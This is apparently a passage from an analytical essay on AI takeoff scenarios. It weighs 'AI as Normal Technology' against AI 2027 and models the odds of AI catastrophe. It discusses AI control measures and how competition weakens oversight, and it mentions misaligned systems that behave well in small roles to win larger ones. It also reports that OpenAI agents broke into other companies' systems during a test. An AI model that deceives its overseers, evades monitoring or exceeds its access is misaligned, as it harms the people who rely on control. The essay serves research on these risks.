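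Governments can change the order in which kinds of work are automated to some extent, because law is one of the causes of unevenness. They could keep people in the courts and the army by requiring a person to sign every judgment and give every order to fire. But such rules limit how people use AI, not what it can do, so a ban on hacking would not make a system any worse at hacking. To keep AI from gaining the abilities it would need for a takeover, governments would have to restrict which systems companies build.

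### Whether unevenness is only a stage

If AI eventually masters all kinds of work, uneven automation only delays the question of how the takeoff ends. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve by learning from data. If tasks do not substitute easily for one another, investment flows towards work with little data, and automation spreads to everything. If they substitute easily enough, investment may keep going to the work that already has the most data, leaving machines confined to a few highly productive tasks. The first case is a problem for anyone who relies on weak links for safety, because stronger bottlenecks are more profitable to remove.

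*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour persists even with unlimited computing power if there is a permanent bottleneck, meaning at least one essential physical task that is impossible to automate. However, nobody has identified a physical task that people can do and no machine ever could.

Recent progress suggests that robots may catch up fairly soon. In April 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported Stanford's finding that robots still failed at about 88% of household tasks. Playground measures progress by the odds that the best system outscores a leading robot model from 2024. Those odds had doubled about every five months for two years, but from September 2026 they doubled about every five weeks. Performance on precision tasks, which had shown no measurable progress in the year to August, also improved.

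Playground calculates that another year at the autumn's pace would let the best system finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks on the real-robot benchmark, at roughly three minutes and $12 per task. At the older pace, it would finish about a quarter. This projection extrapolates a year from only three months of progress, and Playground sells robot evaluations. The researchers Williams interviewed disagreed about whether models like Astra would ever replace specialised robot software, since Astra pauses for seconds between movements and is too large to run on board a robot. Still, experts have recently underestimated robots. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the roboticist Benjie Holson devised a set of household challenges when he thought home robots were 15 years away, and that robots were folding laundry within months.

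The gap between mental and physical work therefore looks temporary, though it might last from a few years to a few decades. Gaps that come from law or preference could last longer. People may always want human judges, and they wouldn't pay to watch robots play tennis for long. But people would have less bargaining power if they kept only the jobs that others preferred humans to do than if they still did essential work, such as keeping the electricity on. They would lose most of that power as machines took over the last essential tasks, which is also when the arithmetic of bottlenecks predicts the greatest acceleration.

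## AI as a normal technology

The central idea of *AI as Normal Technology* is that even if machines could do every kind of work, hospitals, courts and companies might take decades to let them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still bring enormous change. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that will determine its own future.

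Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "AI as a normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool. They predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future and that its transformative effects will take decades. They also recommend treating it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, AI could be a tool now and stop being one in ten years, and people could ignore good advice about how to treat it.

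### Why rapid invention need not bring rapid change

The argument draws on the theory of how innovations spread. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages, each with its own limits on speed.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
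| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Capable models are still unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

A model that passes the bar exam has made progress only at the first stage, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. At the second stage, the health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars show how slow the loop between products and use can be. AlphaZero learned to play board games better than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but for safety, each round on real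 roads could be only somewhat larger than the last, and the process took more than two decades.

The last stage may be the slowest. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took a generation. Some institutions hardly adapt at all. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

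Suppose a new ability takes two years to invent, three to turn into a product, five to reach its early users and twenty to change how institutions work. If AI made invention instantaneous, the whole process would still take twenty-eight years instead of thirty. AI would shorten it much more if it could also speed up the later stages, but Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits on those stages lie outside AI systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design.

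"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities keep rising fast, which is quite different from predicting a technical plateau. Interest in the essay surged in 2025 when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. Narayanan and Kapoor called the reaction strange, because neither a weak product nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their thesis.

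### Why they expect people to stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor think that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People have always used tools to increase their power, so the fair comparison is between AI and people assisted by AI. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI system trying to take over would lack one of the means that takeover scenarios often include.

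"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people can control AI without first giving it the right values. Auditors can test a system before its release, and monitors can watch for unusual behaviour while it runs. Under the security principle of least privilege, each system gets only the access its job requires. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, expects most human work eventually to consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which also redefined work almost completely. He cites radiology as a warning against hasty predictions. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but projections now show the profession growing for decades.

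Another safeguard is that a system would have to work reliably in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important decisions. This should catch systems that misunderstand instructions or lack common sense, but not the systems in Christiano's account, which behave well in minor roles in order to be given important ones.

### Resilience before nonproliferation

Slow adoption of AI doesn't protect people from criminals who use it, because an attacker can start at once, while a hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before relying on it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the economy but not of the risks. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

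One possible defence is nonproliferation, keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. This has worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck for AI. The basic techniques are public, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to license new models, restrict downloadable ones and perhaps control the movement of researchers. Even then, one discovery that made training cheaper could make those abilities widely available, leaving a society that had relied on scarcity unprepared.

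Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. After the first internet worms, companies paid people to report flaws, and software makers improved their browsers and released fixes faster. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have been free for years, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems best. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

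The history is less reassuring than it sounds, because for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth either. Resilience, their preferred defence, also depends on many agencies, companies and local bodies acting together. They admit that the US government is not known for being good at such coordination, and think this is why restrictions on a few AI companies look so tempting.

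### What had changed by November 2026

According to the 2025 guide, the original essay says little about recursive self-improvement because Narayanan and Kapoor thought that researchers were nowhere close to it, and that bottlenecks outside AI systems would keep it from leading to superintelligence anyway. A footnote adds that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

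By the following summer, the exception had become part of the main argument. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He urged researchers to take that possibility seriously, but denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

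In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a nonprofit that will study what limits AI's effects on society. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and the first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. They doubt that self-improvement is close, partly because AI agents did badly at open-ended research in their CRUX study. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), by members of the CRUX team, adds that some bottlenecks may go unnoticed until they start to block progress, as the shortage of power for data centres once did. But it also says to expect "dramatic returns" if the remaining bottlenecks turn out to be easy to remove.

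The original argument was meant to hold however fast AI methods improved, so this is less of a reversal than it may seem. The bigger change is that in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control did not require "drastic policy interventions", but the 2026 announcement says that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They still expect people and organisations to set the pace, and they still treat alignment (giving AI the right goals) as one defence among several.

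Kapoor and colleagues now criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. If someone objects that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs, Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could speed up the trials. This creates some tension with the older argument, because slow trials and slow offices also give people time to adapt. Removing a bottleneck brings the benefits sooner but shortens that time, unless the reforms also help institutions react faster.

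### "Profoundly abnormal technology"

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied to the original essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It disagrees mainly about self-improvement, which it expected within two to ten years and thinks would make most of the supposed limits irrelevant. It also disputes the claim that adoption is slow even now.

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital that bought a sepsis predictor needed management approval, a large budget and staff training, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion needs only a phone. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

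Their scenario needs only AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI early. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. If they reached superintelligence, it could help them overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. That would also shorten the last twenty years of the thirty-year example.

The AI Futures Project doesn't accept that two decades of work on self-driving cars show a limit on how fast AI can develop. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may only show how much data today's AI needs. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles raised the good objection that learners steer correctly through a corner without being able to say how, which suggests that people bring inherited skills to the task and don't simply learn from fewer examples.

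The reply's argument about control compares ordinary criminals with a national intelligence agency. Good passwords and filters stop most criminals, but an agency with a state's resources will find another way in. Organisations that defend against spies therefore also try to ensure their staff are loyal. Better defensive tools don't help if the AI guarding a system shares the attacker's goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. The AI Futures Project compares this with early March 2020, when some people saw Covid-19 cases growing exponentially and others thought predicting a pandemic still required too many unproven assumptions. The example shows that waiting for proof can use up the time for preparation, though a single case doesn't show that such worries are usually right.

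Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may not use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. Many doctors use AI to transcribe their notes, but about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The gap between these two uses suggests that much of the dispute is about what counts as using AI.

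This answer works well for doctors but less well for AI companies, which need no retraining to use their own products. The guide also claims that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a test, which fits poorly with that claim. The damage was small, but it happened without institutions such as hospitals or ministries adopting the technology.

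### Slow change can still be new

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum essay, accepts that change will be slow, and says that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

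Narayanan and Kapoor answer that normal technologies are often unpredictable, and that nobody foresaw what cars or social media would do to society. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology" but feared it would not convey their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. They use "normal" to mean that people should study and govern AI as they have other powerful general-purpose technologies.

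That answers Zuckerman better than it answers the forum essay. Cars were also unpredictable, but no car could run the company that made it. The blog post *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) reduces the whole dispute to whether AI can eventually do everything people do, "including manage other AIs". If it can, it could also take over the job of controlling AI. Theahura mainly argues that nobody has explained why AI couldn't reach that point, which shifts the burden of proof but doesn't show that it will.

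### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. The groups agree that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, when AI automates one task, people can probably move to another, and industries hand over work gradually as they come to trust it. The groups also agree that if strong AGI arrived and came into use within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all".

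They disagree about how likely that is. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory can produce strong AGI by enlarging its models. They think it would have to develop through long experience in the real world, which would limit how fast it could arrive, and they expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The three signatories who helped write *AI 2027* gave median dates between 2030 and 2035, although their group has since moved its forecasts much earlier. These three added that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, if it surpassed people at most jobs long before it surpassed them at nearly all.

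Both groups expected the world of early 2029 to look much like that of 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science by itself. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This is some evidence against that forecast, though Claude did not work alone.

In the statement, both groups also say that alignment is unsolved and that tests often fail to detect misaligned AI. They therefore agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. The normal-technology view assumes that people will continue to withhold this kind of control, but it doesn't assume that AI has good intentions.

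### What adoption figures can show

Individuals have taken up AI quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* found that 62% of people in the United States reported using it by May 2026. But many users spend little time on it. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults had tried generative AI, and it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

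Firms have moved more slowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of American firms, found that 18% used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms adopt sooner. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50–60% used AI. Most adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it to assist with tasks.

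The firms expected adoption to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. At that rate, 8 percentage points a year, it would take nine years to go from 18% to 90%. Adoption often speeds up in the middle, so nine years may be too long, but the adoption figures count any use of AI. A firm that uses AI to write its advertisements counts as an adopter, even though it may be decades away from letting AI run its factories.

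People interpret these figures differently depending on what they think matters. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. But Lee Vinsel, who writes about the history of technology, told a conference of historians that people are taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, in remarks published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026). Both can be right, because the number of users has grown unusually fast while the depth of use has not.

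Both camps expect gradual adoption before strong AGI, so the figures cannot settle the main dispute. *AI 2027* would also predict slow uptake by insurance firms in 2026. Evidence from the AI companies is more useful, and it favours the AI Futures Project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes employees writing code by hand until 2023, copying short passages from chatbots until 2025, and then using agents that write whole files. METR later found that AI was speeding up the company's progress, which suggests that this use was more than superficial. One industry has therefore gone through all four of Narayanan's stages in a few years, but that industry makes the technology and did not have to satisfy patients or voters.

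### Whether this is a slow takeoff under another name

The world that Narayanan and Kapoor describe has no takeoff on Bostrom's scale. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea, so they don't predict slow progress towards it. Christiano's test gives a similar result, because they expect growth like that which followed electricity or the internet. As long as their description holds, AI development is neither a fast nor a slow takeoff.

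The normal-technology scenario resembles the start of a gradual loss of control. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, just as machines now do far more physical work than people. Kulveit and colleagues begin from almost the same expectation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that even then people will control AI systems and decide how to use them, and that institutions can't do without those roles. Of the three conditions for gradual loss of control, they mainly reject replacement. They also doubt that the change would be irreversible, because the long path from an invention to its effects gives people many chances to intervene.

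Competition could weaken both safeguards. Suppose a reviewer can check 50 of an AI system's decisions a day and the system makes 5,000. A firm that checks every decision needs 100 reviewers, while a rival that checks one in a hundred needs only one. If each system's output then grows tenfold, the careful firm needs 1,000 reviewers, while the rival can keep its single reviewer, who now sees one decision in a thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that when a person must approve every decision, that person tends to become a rubber stamp, or else the arrangement loses out to a less safe one. They therefore prefer audits and automatic monitoring. But if other AI systems do most of the monitoring, people depend on AI to know whether they are still in control.

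Loss of control also does not require AI as capable as strong AGI. A contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a forum discussion, suggests that chief executives might hand over many of their decisions, even on strategy, to narrow AI tools. Each tool would be ordinary, and the executive would still hold the title and have the authority to overrule any of them. But after ten years of following their advice, the executive might not know enough to overrule them.

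The law can change what competition rewards. A doctor who lets a chatbot treat patients unsupervised risks a malpractice suit, and regulators can keep an unsafe device off the market. If courts make firms pay for their systems' mistakes, a firm with only one reviewer may lose more in damages than it saves in wages. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect races to cut corners to vary by industry, and want rules written for each. Their argument is plausible for medicine and aviation, where victims can identify the harm and sue, but less so for the slow loss of political influence, which gives nobody grounds for a lawsuit.

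The argument of "AI as Normal Technology" is least plausible for armies, which Narayanan and Kapoor exclude from their analysis because military AI is secret and has its own dynamics. Lawfare quotes an order by the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to build AI into various military systems. In it, Hegseth says that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Competition is thus already pushing against caution in the armed forces, where soldiers' ability to refuse orders is one of the last checks on a government. Because Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the armed forces, their argument can't show that people will keep this check.

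Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower harms. They think that if AI is a normal technology, the most important dangers include mass job losses in some occupations, growing inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy. They connect these with what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk. Her account relies a good deal on attackers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor worry about capitalism continuing on its present course. They consider such harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

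"AI as Normal Technology" uses the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. It brought terrible working conditions and great inequality, which later gave rise to socialist movements. Workers could press for change partly because factories couldn't run without them. The precedent is therefore reassuring only if people remain necessary, which is also what keeps this future from becoming a gradual loss of control.

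### What comes afterwards

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to say what follows the stage they describe, though they don't claim that progress will stop there. They compare their position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about life in an industrial society but could not have predicted computers. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025, and they refused to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045. They think such forecasts make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence, and that politics and institutions could still produce very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*.

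The AI Futures Project guessed from the comparison that the next stage might be 50 to 100 years away. It objected that a crisis in 50 years would still affect people's children, who would have reason to wish that someone had prepared. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that strong institutions are the best preparation for dangers nobody can foresee. But they say nothing about the next stage, so the normal-technology view covers only the period before it. AI could develop as a normal technology until 2060, for example, and then take off at any speed.

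## Repairing the argument with wider categories, longer horizons or probabilities

A defender of the two-case argument can accept that plateaus, bans and decades of normal technology are possible and still try to save the conclusion. They can widen "slow" to cover everything that isn't fast, look far enough ahead that plateaus and bans have time to end, or give up certainty and estimate how likely catastrophe is across all the cases together.

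### Letting "slow" mean "not fast"

If "slow" means "not fast", exactly one of the two words applies to every world, so premise 1 has to be true. But premise 3 then means that people gradually lose control in every world without a fast takeoff, and a single exception refutes it.

AI could plateau at a level too low to replace the people whom institutions depend on, or a worldwide ban could hold it at that level. Hospitals and ministries could also adopt AI slowly over a century while people keep the final say. These exceptions to premise 3 don't have to be likely, because premise 3 rules them out entirely.

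The repair can seem to work because the category keeps its name while its meaning changes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which AI keeps improving until it can do most of what people do. A category that covers everything that isn't fast also includes worlds where AI stagnates, and their argument doesn't apply to those.

Moving the boundary is a more modest version of the same repair. If every takeoff shorter than ten years counts as fast and every longer one as slow, moderate takeoffs no longer fall into a gap. But this still leaves out worlds with no takeoff at all.

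A defender might also widen "catastrophe" to include any disaster involving AI, such as a war, a surveillance state or an accumulative collapse. Premise 3 would then be easier to believe of a world where AI barely improves, but the conclusion would weaken from "humanity will lose control of its future" to "AI development will lead to at least one disaster." The weaker claim is probably true, but people could have said the same of aviation.

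### Looking thousands of years ahead

Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive AI over a few thousand years. Over that period, a plateau that ends in 2100 is only a delay. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance that somebody has the missing idea and the plateau ends. The plateau then has a 99% chance of lasting ten years, a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 5% chance of lasting three thousand years.

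A long horizon also makes it harder for people to keep powerful AI under control. Cappelen and colleagues point out that most safety techniques depend on something fallible, such as a person who approves dangerous actions or a switch that turns a system off. Small risks add up over time. To keep the total risk below 5% over three thousand years, people would have to keep the annual risk below about one in 58,000. AI could help to make AI safer, but Cappelen and colleagues expect danger and safety to advance unevenly, with defences lagging behind each new ability. Developers with a perfectly controlled system might also be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power.

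These sums assume that the annual risk doesn't fall much. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the total risk never exceeds about 14%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that risk would fall so steadily, mainly because new abilities keep bringing new dangers. A plateau brings no new abilities, so a long horizon matters there mostly because the plateau has more time to end.

Lengthening the horizon therefore strengthens the two-case argument, since many apparent exceptions turn out to be postponements, but it also makes the argument much less useful to anyone who has to decide something now. If a ban postponed a catastrophe from 2040 to 2540, it would still be true that AI development ends in catastrophe, but about twenty more generations would have lived their lives. People in 2540 would also know things about AI that nobody knows today, so a present estimate of their chances can't be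 worth much. A long horizon matters most for choices that later generations could not reverse.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) notes that a small but constant yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI makes extinction certain over a long enough horizon. At 0.01% a year, humanity would last 10,000 years on average. In replying to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree that over thousands of years there is a serious risk that states will cause extinction-scale catastrophes. If a nuclear war destroyed humanity in 3100, during a long technical plateau, AI development would have ended without an AI catastrophe.

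Cappelen and colleagues say their challenges also apply to shorter periods. But over a fifty-year period, a plateau or a ban counts as an escape if it lasts only fifty years, and the defender again has to show that it won't last that long.

### Four layers of survival

The third repair is to drop the claim that every future ends in catastrophe and argue instead that the overall chance of catastrophe is too high to accept. This requires a way to combine the cases.

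Cappelen and colleagues treat their four survival stories as layers of protection. They compare the layers to tossing up to four weighted coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails.

chance of destruction = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

Here *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* are the chances of success for four layers: a technical plateau, a cultural plateau (a lasting ban), alignment (AI whose goals lead it to spare people) and oversight (detecting and disabling dangerous systems). Each is the chance that the layer works if all the earlier ones have failed. For example, *c* is the chance of a lasting ban in a world where science would allow dangerous AI. Defining the chances this way avoids a dispute about how to classify a world that has both a ban and a scientific barrier. In the paper's analogy, a castaway who might be picked up by either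 of two shipping companies needs to know how likely the second is to send a boat if the first doesn't.

The paper works out the result for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
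| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Because the formula multiplies probabilities, a moderate disagreement about each layer produces a much larger one about the result. The strong optimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, and so estimates a chance of destruction 6,561 times smaller.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. They support this with a simpler calculation. If there is an 80% chance that a plateau of either kind saves humanity, that leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. Even someone this confident of a plateau would have to give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of working to keep the overall risk below 5%.

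Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds* that indifference leads to a higher risk than one might first think, because of how the layers are related. The moderate optimist's row of 50% figures, which looks like the natural choice for a person who has no idea, is only one way to be indifferent. The coin game, for example, has five possible endings: survival at the first, second, third or fourth toss, or destruction. A person who treats these endings, rather than the two sides of each coin, as equally likely puts the chance of destruction at 20% instead of 6.25%.

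### Survival stories that nobody listed

The formula gives the right answer only if the list includes every way to survive. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Dung (2025) describes one that the list seems to miss. Suppose many superhuman AI systems exist, with goals that conflict with people's and with one another's. Their abilities keep rising, so there is no plateau. They are not aligned, and some have escaped human control entirely, so there is no oversight in any normal sense. Humanity survives because any system that tried to take over would face opposition from all the others. Dung suggests that a similar reason may explain why no single person has yet destroyed humanity.

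If the list leaves out ways of surviving, the true risk is lower than the formula's result, which is then an upper bound.

Dung argues that adding a fifth layer called "any other way of surviving" would make the list complete without improving the estimate, because nobody can judge how likely a set of possibilities is without some idea of what it contains. Widening "slow" to "not fast" has the same problem. Overlooking a scenario can distort the estimate even if the list covers it. If people who estimate the chance of oversight never think of a stalemate between machines, their figure will be too low, whether or not a stalemate counts as oversight.

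Dung's remedy is to also list ways AI could destroy humanity and add up their probabilities. That list will also have gaps, so its total is a lower bound, and the true probability should lie between the lower and upper bounds. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues accept the objection in principle. They are willing to add competing AI systems as a fifth survival story, though they are unsure that several superintelligences would be safer than one. If the systems bargained, those with good goals might win people a share of the world's resources. But the systems might fight instead, and those with good goals might be weaker. They also doubt that leaving out stories nobody has thought of matters much. They compare the problem to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons for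 staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. There could be others, but it would be odd if one of them kept the friend at home.

The comparison is too reassuring, because people know why guests miss parties from seeing it happen many times, and nobody has seen a species survive superintelligence. Still, the reply is right about the arithmetic in one respect. A forgotten layer with a 20% chance of working reduces every result by a fifth, so the moderate optimist's 6.25% becomes 5%. The layer would need a more than 84% chance of working to bring that figure below 1%, and it would be strange to have overlooked something so reliable. The pessimist's figure falls further in absolute terms, from 65.6% to 52.5%.

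The result is an upper bound only on the kind of destruction that the paper defines. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over an AI race even if nobody ever builds powerful AI. Their formula counts any world where science or a ban keeps AI weak as a success, even if such a war destroys that world, so the bound doesn't cover every catastrophe that AI development might cause.

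### A branch where transformative AI never arrives

Growiec and Prettner avoid the problem of listing plateaus by starting with a yes-or-no question. Does transformative AI, which they define as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, arrive within a given period? If it does, they ask whether AI takes over the most important decisions, so that people can no longer interfere. After a takeover, they ask whether the AI's goals are misaligned. If the goals are good at first, they ask whether the AI is non-corrigible, meaning that it can't correct its goals when these turn out to be harmful. With *p*₁ to *p*₄ as the chances of answering yes,

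p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

The first term is the chance that misaligned AI takes over. The second covers AI that starts well and goes wrong later, for instance because rapid growth has unforeseen side effects. If all four chances are 50%, the total is about 19%.

This formula doesn't include the speed of takeoff. Plateaus, bans and shortages all fall into the branch where transformative AI doesn't arrive in time, which has probability 1 − *p*₁, without anyone having to list them. Growiec and Prettner call this outcome "more of the same" and expect it to bring at most a moderate rise in growth. Their definition of takeover is also broad enough to include people handing over decisions voluntarily because competitors have already done so, which is close to a gradual loss of control. But in their model the loss of control is not itself the catastrophe, since AI that is aligned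 and corrigible goes on to serve people well. Someone who regards permanent loss of control as catastrophic in itself would have to add that outcome to p(doom).

Growiec and Prettner's model covers every case because it first divides outcomes by whether transformative AI arrives. They then assume that the branch without transformative AI carries no existential risk from AI. Kasirzadeh and Vredenburgh would object that modest AI could still contribute to a permanent collapse. Growiec and Prettner also treat the branch where transformative AI arrives and people stay in charge as free of existential risk, though they say that accidents and deliberate misuse would make the real total risk higher.

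Every figure also depends on the period it covers. Suppose transformative AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year until it comes, and the other three chances are each 50%. The chance of doom is then 10% over a decade, 29% over fifty years and 36% over a century. Two people who agree about everything except how far ahead to look can therefore give very different answers.

Quite different beliefs can also produce the same total. In the paper's illustrations, putting every chance at 50% gives a total of about 20%. So does ruling out plateaus by treating transformative AI as certain, with a 30% chance of takeover, a 30% chance of misalignment and a 50% chance that it can't correct itself. Growiec and Prettner chose these numbers to fit well-known opinions, and say that as far as they know, nobody has asked experts for the four chances separately.

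Defenders of the two-case argument may not need a high total probability to justify much of what they want. Growiec and Prettner calculate what a benevolent planner would pay to avoid extinction. On their main assumptions, even a low probability of extinction justifies large spending on AI safety, and if the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to build transformative AI at all. The result can reverse if extra wealth makes people better off without limit, because a small chance of limitless benefit can then outweigh a risk of extinction.

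### A worked example with five branches

Suppose somebody assigns these invented figures to the rest of this century. "Other" contains moderate takeoffs, uneven automation and AI as a normal technology.

| Future | Chance of this future | Risk of catastrophe in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 20% | 50% | 10.0% |
| Slow takeoff | 30% | 30% | 9.0% |
| Plateau | 20% | 3% | 0.6% |
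| Halt | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Other | 20% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 23.1% |

Now suppose the same person believes takeoff must be fast or slow. The other three rows disappear, and the remaining chances have to add up to 100%, so fast rises from 20% to 40% and slow from 30% to 60%. The risk becomes 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 30% = 38%. The person still thinks each kind of takeoff is as dangerous as before, so the extra 15 points come entirely from ruling out outcomes that had a combined 50% chance.

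38% is still the correct probability of catastrophe if takeoff turns out to be fast or slow. It overstates the total probability here because the omitted futures are safer on average, with a risk of about 8%. If they were more dangerous than the listed ones, leaving them out would make the total too low.

If "slow" means "not fast", the category includes more futures, but a smaller share of them end badly. On the same figures, everything except a fast takeoff has a combined chance of 80% and an average risk of 16%, roughly half the risk of a slow takeoff in the narrow sense.

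They also show how Dung's two bounds work. Suppose the person has no idea how dangerous "other" is. The chances of catastrophe in the four remaining rows add up to 20.1%, which is the lower bound. The chances of survival in those rows add up to 59.9%, so the upper bound is 40.1%. The gap between the bounds is the 20% chance given to "other", and it narrows as people examine more of the futures in that row.

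### What forecasters expect

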